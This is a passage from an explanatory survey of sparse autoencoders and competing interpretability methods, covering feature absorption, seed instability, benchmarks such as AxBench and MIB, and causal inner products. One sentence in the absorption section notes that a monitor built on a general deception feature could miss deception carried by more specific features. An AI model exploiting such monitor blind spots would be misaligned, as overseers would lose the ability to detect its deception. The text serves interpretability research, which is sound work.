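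To interpret a feature, the researchers read passages that activated it strongly and proposed a description. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then graded how well the description fitted about 1,000 passages, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). For four features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the description fitted the passages with the strongest activations well. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images.

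The researchers had chosen these four features for their clarity, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, which are single units inside the model's layers, and found the features more interpretable on average. These tests show how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and left that for later work.

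"Scaling Monosemanticity" works out the meaning of one feature by testing several explanations. The feature was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python code and on the same bug in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. The same misspelling in an English sentence did not activate it, so it was not a general typo detector. Division by zero and invalid inputs also activated it. The paper concludes that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code.

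The researchers steered with a feature by splitting each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. They set the feature to a chosen strength, recomputed the reconstruction, added the error back and let the model continue. With the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum observed strength, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code error feature at 3 times its maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. With the same feature at −5 times its maximum, the model was given faulty code and predicted the output it would have produced without the bug. A feature for addition made the model answer 3 when asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

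The effects match the features' descriptions, which is good evidence that the model uses these directions. But the researchers typically had to set features to strengths that never occur in ordinary text, and very extreme values produced nonsense. Single examples also don't show how often steering works or what else it changes.

### The comparison with probe directions

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether they could find equally useful directions without an SAE. They took seven features that had already steered the model successfully and that they could find from one or two example texts. For each feature, they computed the difference in mean last-token activations between those texts and similar ones without the concept. They call these directions linear probes, although they trained no classifier.

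For gender bias and agreement, the difference in means steered about as well as the feature. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the feature steered usefully. The researchers also looked at the texts that scored highest on each probe direction, as they had done for the features, but could not tell from these texts what any of the directions meant.

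The paper doesn't explain this failure, but the small number of examples is a likely cause. In the two-group example, the true difference in means was (2, 1), and each group had a horizontal variance of 4. If we estimate the difference from one random point in each group, the horizontal error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8, which is larger than the true horizontal difference of 2. With 100 points in each group, the standard deviation falls to 0.28. A direction from one or two texts therefore largely reflects other differences between them, such as topic or wording, and the texts that score highest on it may share any of these.

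Templeton and colleagues limit their conclusion to this few-example setting. They note that most applications allow more examples, in which case probe directions may steer as well as features or better. The choice of cases also favoured the SAE, because the researchers already knew that all seven features could steer the model. They tuned the strength of the probe directions by hand and judged the results by reading them.

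The stronger argument for SAEs is that they can find a concept nobody would have thought to label. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. Setting that feature to twice its maximum made the model give the word and say that it could not forget it. Once a dictionary exists, finding such a feature usually takes only one or a few prompts. However, Templeton and colleagues expect that extracting all the features from every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

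### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The finer concepts may well be real, but this feature splitting means that no single feature is the correct one for "San Francisco".

Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

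A more serious fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on some of its own examples because a more specific feature accounts for them instead. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the activation for the word "lion" is their sum. An SAE could reconstruct this activation using both features at strength 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. But if the dictionary vector for "lion" points along the sum, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower when the "starts with L" feature is inactive on "lion".

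*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both faults by testing whether features could identify a word's first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same procedure and describes it in detail. A linear probe first finds the model's direction for each letter, and a second probe selects the SAE features that best predict that letter. The absorption rate is the share of cases in which these features miss the letter. A letter counts as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one example, the letter L needed two features, while a second feature made little difference for N. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher absorption rates. A wider dictionary may therefore include rarer concepts but have more gaps in its general features. A safety monitor that uses a general deception feature could miss the kinds of deception that have their own features.

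Geometry also limits what extra features can do. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a finite set of examples, one feature can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex regions around the two groups don't overlap. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Requiring several features to be active at once selects a smaller region, but it is still convex, so it cannot exclude other examples that lie between the concept's own. The paper concludes that splitting does not always work, especially when the task is to separate a subtype from the rest of its category.

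### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the features of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if a single feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it for both the encoder and decoder vectors. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30 per cent of them. Two SAEs for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42 per cent. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

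Agreement between dictionaries from different training runs fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the activation penalty than for TopK SAEs. Many features that appeared in only one dictionary still had good explanations, so a single training run misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but should not be read as a complete list of the features a model uses.

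*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a larger experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs of about 16,000 features each, trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The percentage is not directly comparable with the one from the Llama test, which used a larger model and dictionary.

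Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns, and 39 per cent of their explanations mentioned substrings, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. Yet the unstable features from different runs spanned similar subspaces, just as different pairs of vectors can span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs. These dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and explained about as much variance.

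### Random baselines

Reproducible features with sensible explanations could still be artefacts of the method. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and others found that SAEs can yield plausible automatic explanations even for a language model with random weights.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each activation had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none.

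For real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B, nobody knows the right answer, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. One kind had random dictionary vectors that training could not change, and another had random encoder vectors. In a softer version, training could move each dictionary vector, but its cosine with its random starting position had to stay at 0.8 or more. The headline scores are close:

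| Test | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, the softer version is only partly random. A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction. A cosine of 0.8 allows it to turn by 37 degrees, which can raise its cosine with that direction to about 0.6. The SAEs with fully random parts explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 at changing facts, but one of them matched the ordinary SAE's 0.70 at detecting concepts with a single feature. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, so a good score on that test is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole. Korznikov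 and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Why a low loss is not enough

The SAE loss rewards accurate reconstruction from a few features. It has no term for whether those features match the concepts the model uses. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the consequences in an ideal case where every activation is exactly a sum of concept directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$. If concepts are so rare that two hardly ever occur together, the reconstruction loss is approximately

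$$\tilde{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j\,\lVert w_j - D\,\sigma(E w_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $E$ contains the encoder vectors, $D$ contains the dictionary vectors, and $\sigma$ is the activation rule, such as ReLU or TopK. The weight $M_j$ is larger for concepts that occur often and strongly.

This loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs every concept direction, but an SAE can reconstruct them all without finding any of them. Suppose the concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder vectors are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The first concept gives the two features strengths 1 and 2, and the second gives them strengths 2 and 1. With the dictionary vectors (−1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3), both reconstructions are perfect, although neither feature matches either concept. This solution would be possible in a TopK SAE that allows two active features. The penalty in Anthropic's loss would raise the loss for this solution,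 but the theory's loss omits that penalty.

Training can also get stuck before the loss reaches zero. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill leads to its lowest value. Tang and colleagues prove that their loss is piecewise biconvex. If we fix which features are active for which concepts, the loss is convex in the dictionary vectors for any fixed encoder and in the encoder vectors for any fixed dictionary, but not necessarily in both together. Training can therefore stop at a spurious partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the dictionary cannot lower the loss, even though a better solution exists.

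In the example, the concepts are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and at most one feature can be active at a time. Feature 1 has the encoder vector (1, 1) and the dictionary vector (0.5, 0.5), and feature 2 is dead. Feature 1 is active at strength 1 for both concepts and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), which gives a total squared error of 1. Changing only the dictionary vector can't reduce this error, because (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the two concepts, and neither can changing only the strengths. An SAE with one feature per concept would have zero error, but gradient descent doesn't move towards it because the gradient here is zero.

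Restarting dead features can move training away from such a point. When Tang and colleagues did this after 5,000 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower than in ordinary training. They also prove that if one feature can cover all the subtypes of a category, another arrangement is possible in which a separate feature absorbs one subtype. The proof shows that absorption can occur, but not how often. The theory leaves out the threshold constants $b_i$ and assumes that concepts are extremely rare, so it is only a rough guide to real SAEs.

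Tang and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 1,000 concept directions in 768 dimensions. They counted a direction as found if a feature's encoder vector matched it with a cosine above 0.95. TopK SAEs found 85 per cent of the directions, while SAEs with the activation penalty found none. Paulo and Belrose had seen more agreement between seeds in SAEs with the activation penalty than in TopK SAEs, so a dictionary that is consistent across seeds does not necessarily contain the right directions. Results on artificial data also depend on the set-up. BatchTopK, a variant that chooses the largest activations across a batch of tokens, also found 85 per cent in this test. It was one of three types that found only 7 to 9 per cent in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which used far more directions in far fewer dimensions.

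As a partial remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a term to the loss that pulls some features towards known concept directions. On the artificial data, anchoring increased the share of other directions recovered by TopK SAEs from 85 to 88 per cent. On activations from an image model, where they used the average of each labelled class as a stand-in for the true direction, the share rose from 0 to 24 per cent. But outside artificial data, anchoring requires labelled examples, which ordinary SAEs do not need.

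## Probes and dictionaries on the same tests

When Anthropic compared SAE features with difference-in-means directions, it computed each direction from only one or two example texts. In 2025 several groups ran larger comparisons and gave the supervised methods more labelled examples, often a hundred or more per concept. SAEs usually did worse than simpler methods. Defenders of SAEs reply that the researchers picked the wrong features, or that SAEs are for finding unknown concepts, which these tests don't measure.

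### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods for detecting concepts and steering with them, using two layers each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained by Google DeepMind. For each layer, the researchers sampled 500 concepts from a language model's descriptions of the SAE's own features, published on the website Neuronpedia.

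For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses without it. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. The detection test used new responses, including some designed to mislead. If the concept were river banks, a misleading response might mention a bank that lends money.

To test steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions and steered it towards an unrelated concept while it answered. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

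$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't do well by producing nonsense that contains the concept. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers for the main methods. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the model's activations.

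| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not tested |

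The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered the model more than twice as well. Sadeghi and Becker found the same kind of gap for truthfulness, and here it appears across hundreds of concepts.

The SAE's low detection score is partly due to labelling. The test passages matched the feature's written description, so a feature with a wrong description would fail even if it represented some other concept perfectly. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. They acknowledge that the automatic descriptions contributed to the SAEs' poor results, and add that many of them describe particular words rather than abstract ideas.

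The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, because responses written to include a concept tend to use its vocabulary. The small differences among the best detectors therefore don't show which method represents meaning best.

The methods differ more clearly in their steering scores, but the averages exaggerate the lead of the difference in means over the SAE. When the two were compared on each concept, with ties counted as half a win, the difference in means beat the SAE about 59 per cent of the time. Its lead was also much smaller at the later layer of the larger model, where it scored 0.158 and the SAE scored 0.140. Prompting scored far higher than both in every setting, reaching about 1.07 on the larger model.

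### ReFT-r1: one vector for both jobs

Of the methods that steer along a single direction, only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues designed it to learn detection and steering together. It learns one vector $w$ of length 1 for each concept, and its detection score for token $j$ is

$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j\cdot w)$$

where $h_j$ is the token's activation. During training, it averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every activation:

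$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathrm{Top}_k} a_j\Big)\,w$$

Suppose $w$ is (0.6, 0.8), $k$ is 2, and four tokens have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two highest average 4, so every activation moves by 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). The model then tries to predict a response that contains the concept, and training adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda\sum_{j\notin\mathrm{Top}_k} a_j$$

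The first term is small when the shifted model gives the response a high probability, so $w$ has to move the output toward that response. The second term penalises the scores outside the top $k$, here 1 and 0, which keeps detection scores low on most tokens. The size of the shift depends on the detection scores, so a vector that steers well but detects nothing in the text would produce no shift during training.

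Wu and colleagues also trained a vector only to make the responses more likely, with no detection step. It scored only 0.026 for steering, though it also differed from ReFT-r1 in that its length was not fixed at 1. ReFT-r1 did not differ significantly from the best detectors in detection, and its steering score was more than twice that of the difference in means.

ReFT-r1 can also produce a dictionary. The researchers trained one vector for each of 16,000 concepts from the Gemma Scope list, using synthetic examples that cost less than 0.006 US cents each. The dictionary is as large as some SAE dictionaries, and every vector is labeled with its concept from the start. Adding a concept doesn't require retraining the other vectors, but someone has to think of the concept first.

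### Probes built on SAE features

An SAE can also supply the inputs for a probe. The probe then fits weights to the strengths of a few features instead of thousands of raw coordinates. If the features match human concepts, a few should be enough, and the probe should need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball.

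Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they took the last token's activation, selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They compared this with methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

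If researchers try many SAE probes and report the one that does best on the test set, its score may be high by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best method for each task on validation data, and only then measuring its AUROC on the test set. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raised the average test AUROC.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. This isn't surprising, since an ordinary probe has enough data here. The researchers therefore made the tasks harder, expecting the SAE's interpretable features to help:

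| Difficulty | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test texts in another language, with altered names or in harder versions | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

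For label noise and distribution shift, the validation data would have misled the engineer, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The distribution-shift test covered only eight tasks.

On one of those tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond in several languages, so researchers have to check case by case whether a feature represents an idea or a string of words.

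An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest depended on a weak baseline. That study combined information from every token by taking each feature's highest value in the text. This works for SAE features but badly for raw coordinates, which have no meaning on their own. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined SAE features this way, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 per cent of tasks. They then used a method for raw activations that learns how much weight to put on each token, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

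Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing may be an unfavourable test for SAEs, because even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a linear probe only a little.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems in March 2025. Its SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary linear probes when detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. This was notable because the same company had built Gemma Scope.

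### Swapping one variable between two inputs

AxBench tests whether a direction can add a concept to a text. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one variable and change it without changing anything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this by patching, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto, but they copied only part of an activation.

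One task, from the earlier benchmark *RAVEL* (2024), concerns a city's country, continent and language. Suppose the prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the second input is about Tokyo. Copying only the continent from Tokyo's activation should change the answer to Asia. If the prompt is about the country instead, the answer should still be France with the same copying. Half of the prompts are about the copied attribute and half about another one, so a method that replaces everything about the city will fail many of them.

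The multiple-choice task separates the position of the correct answer from its letter. In a typical question, a box is brown and the model has to name its colour from four options labelled A to D, with brown in fourth place. If the correct option in a second input is in second place and has the letter K, copying the position from that input should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original question, while copying the letter should make it answer K. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

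Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to copy. It starts with a few random perpendicular directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until swaps along them produce the right answers. If the rows of $R$ are these directions, each of length 1, $h_b$ is the original activation and $h_c$ is the activation from the second input, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + R^{T}R\,(h_c - h_b)$$

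Suppose there is one direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are $h_b$ = (5, 0) and $h_c$ = (0, 10). Their dot products with the direction are 3 and 8, so the swap adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to $h_b$ and gives (8, 4). The result has $h_c$'s value of 8 along the direction and keeps $h_b$'s value of −4 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

Masking, or DBM, instead starts from a fixed set of components and learns which of them to copy. (The letters stand for "desiderata-based masking" in *MIB* and "differential binary masking" in *RAVEL*.) The components can be the activation's raw coordinates, SAE features or principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Each component $i$ gets the value

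$$z_i' = m_i z_i^{c} + (1-m_i)\,z_i^{b}$$

where $z_i^b$ and $z_i^c$ are its values in the two inputs, and $m_i$ is 1 for copied components and 0 for the rest. DBM makes it possible to compare sets of components fairly, because the same labelled data and the same procedure choose from each set.

The table gives each method's score at its best layer, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

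| What the method copies | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 | 93 / 91 |
| Selected raw coordinates | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 | 84 / 73 |
| Selected principal components | 70 / 74 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 | 81 / 74 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 | 65 / 65 |
| The whole activation | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 | 77 / 68 |

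SAE features beat raw coordinates in only two of the eight comparisons, by one point each time. For the answer position, they did worse than copying the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than raw coordinates for this purpose. This result counts against SAEs more than a loss to DAS, because DAS trains its directions on the effect that the benchmark measures. The result also agrees with the original *RAVEL* tests on Llama2-7B, in which a version of DAS trained on several objectives at once did best.

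The success of DAS supports the linear representation hypothesis for these variables, since a few directions are enough to change one attribute and mostly preserve the others. None of the methods could reliably find another variable in the benchmark, the carry in addition. In 17 + 25, the units sum to more than 9, so a person would carry a 1. Copying the carry from 30 + 47, where there is none, should make the model answer 32. On Gemma-2-2B, every method was at chance, and on Llama-3.1-8B even DAS reached only 65 per cent. Either the models do not compute a carry, or they represent it in a form that linear methods can't isolate.

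*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods in a competition based on this benchmark. But a flexible method, like a powerful probe, may learn some of the structure itself rather than find it in the model.

### Choosing better features

One reply to these results is that SAEs contain good steering directions, but researchers have been choosing the wrong features. A feature can be active on texts about baseball without making the model write about baseball. Arad and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and proposed an output score that estimates how well a feature will steer.

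Another problem is that a dictionary feature's automatic description can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A steering test that checked the output for scientists would make this good feature look useless.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted the tag when this share passed a threshold. After discarding rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept up to 50 of the best-matching feature-tag pairs per forum.

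On AxBench's steering test with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study. Features chosen at random, with their Neuronpedia descriptions, scored about as poorly as before. The steering method was much the same, so most of the improvement came from the choice of features and labels. The output score made only a modest difference. Without it, the selected features still steered better than random ones when both kept their old descriptions. These results support the general claim that selection matters, but not the idea that good selection depends mainly on a feature's measured effect on the output.

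Prompting still had the higher overall score, but most of the gap disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer. Steering therefore scores lower mainly because it makes answers less fluent or less faithful to the instruction. The researchers describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and consider it better suited to checking what a feature means than to use in products.

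The comparison with LoRA is also less direct than it looks. AxBench starts with a concept and has each method find a direction for it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with a dictionary and kept the features that clearly matched a tag, so an engineer who needs some other concept may find no feature for it. Their LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags. Their method also requires thousands of tagged posts, so it loses the SAE's advantage of not needing labels.

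In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) ran a steering test modelled on AxBench. Prompting and the supervised method ReFT-r1 still beat every unsupervised method, including their own mixture of factor analyzers, which usually did better than SAEs.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

The other reply is that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, so acting on known ones is the wrong test for them. AxBench, the 113 probing tasks and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark all start with concepts that have already been named. When labelled examples of a concept exist, a method trained on them would be expected to do better. Wu and colleagues accept that their supervised methods require the concepts to be specified in advance, and suggest using these methods alongside SAEs.

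Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of such discoveries, both about faults in their datasets. One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where the feature didn't match the label turned out to be mislabelled. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. This is an advantage of learning without labels, because label errors can't affect the feature itself.

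The task in the other dataset was to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style.

But neither discovery required an SAE. Where the logistic regression disagreed with the grammar labels, the labels were also mostly wrong. For the other dataset, the researchers ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's remaining advantages were practical. Its features already had descriptions and example texts online, and it could separate several patterns that a single probe would combine.

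SAEs also have alternatives that take less compute and don't need labels. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used independent component analysis (ICA), a classical statistical method. It whitens the activations and then searches for a rotation in which the values along each axis look as little like a bell curve as possible. The rationale is that a direction for a specific concept should have values near zero on most tokens and large values on a few, whereas a random direction mixes many concepts, so its values look closer to a bell curve. Liu and Han found that values along SAE dictionary vectors also look less like a bell curve than values along random directions, although SAE training doesn't directly optimize for this.

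They fitted ICA to one million activations per layer in three small models. On a standard set of SAE tests, ICA was competitive with public SAEs at detecting concepts from a few directions. It outperformed them at selectively changing one concept when a small or moderate number of directions were altered. For comparison, Liu and Han report that training Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

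ICA returns at most as many directions as the activation has coordinates, so it has less room for rare concepts than a large SAE dictionary. Liu and Han therefore recommend running ICA on a model first to help decide which layers are worth training an SAE on.

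## Changing the inner product: the causal geometry of output words

Two models can give every word the same probability in every context and still have different angles between their concept directions. The cosine between two concept directions is therefore not a reliable measure of how closely a model relates the two concepts. Park and colleagues instead measure angles with a causal inner product, which they compute from the model's output word vectors.

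### Same predictions, different angles

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words, with the output vectors "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 1), "roi" (2, 0) and "reine" (3, 1). The last two are French for king and queen. In both languages the step from the male word to the female word is (1, 1), so this is the gender direction. The step from English to French is (2, 0), which is at 45 degrees to the gender direction. If the final activation is (−1, 0), the words' scores are 0, −1, −2 and −3, which give probabilities of about 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent.

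If the words move to (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the activation moves to (−2, −1), the scores are still 0, −1, −2 and −3, so the probabilities are the same. But the gender direction is now (0, 1) and the language direction is (1, 0), so the two directions are at right angles.

The same thing works in any number of dimensions. Multiply every output vector $g(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation $f(x)$ by the inverse transpose of $A$, and the matrices cancel:

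$$(A^{-T}f(x))\cdot(A\,g(y)) = f(x)^{T}A^{-1}A\,g(y) = f(x)\cdot g(y)$$

Adding the same vector to every output vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it changes every word's score by the same amount. The training objective depends on the output vectors only through these probabilities, so it doesn't determine the angles between the vectors. Park and colleagues therefore see no obvious reason to expect the ordinary dot product to reflect meaning.

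Multiplication by $A$ keeps parallel lines parallel. If "queen" minus "king" equals "reine" minus "roi" before the multiplication, the two differences are still equal after it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

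### One direction to measure, another to steer

Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently.

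If all the pairs for a concept $W$ differ along one direction $\gamma_W$, that direction measures the concept. The log-odds of the two words in a pair are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, f(x)\cdot\gamma_W$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. A linear probe has the same form, but if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up gender, whereas $\gamma_W$ would not.

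Steering requires a direction $\lambda_W$ that changes the target concept $W$ without changing any concept separable from it, so $\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_W$ must be positive and $\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z$ must be zero for every separable concept $Z$. In the original version of the example, the gender direction (1, 1) does not meet the second condition. Adding half of it to the activation raises the log-odds of both "queen" over "king" and French over English by 1, which increases the French words' share of the probability from 12 to 27 per cent. Adding (0, 1) has the same effect on gender but leaves the French share at 12 per cent.

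### The covariance of the output words

An inner product is causal if causally separable concepts are at right angles under it. Any inner product can be written as $\gamma_W^{T}M\gamma_Z$ for some matrix $M$. If this is zero for every separable pair, then the vector $M\gamma_W$ has an ordinary dot product of zero with every separable $\gamma_Z$, which is what steering requires. The matrix therefore turns the direction that measures a concept into the direction that steers it. (The proof assumes that enough separable concepts exist to rule out every other direction.)

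Finding $M$ directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this with an assumption about the vocabulary: if we draw a word at random from the list of all tokens, learning that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the word list, because in running text the two may well be correlated. It leads them to the inverse covariance of the output vectors:

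$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\,v, \qquad \lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\gamma_W$$

In the example, the covariance and its inverse are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g) = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the gender direction (1, 1) by the inverse gives (0, 4), which points the same way as the successful steering vector (0, 1) and has a dot product of zero with the language direction (2, 0).

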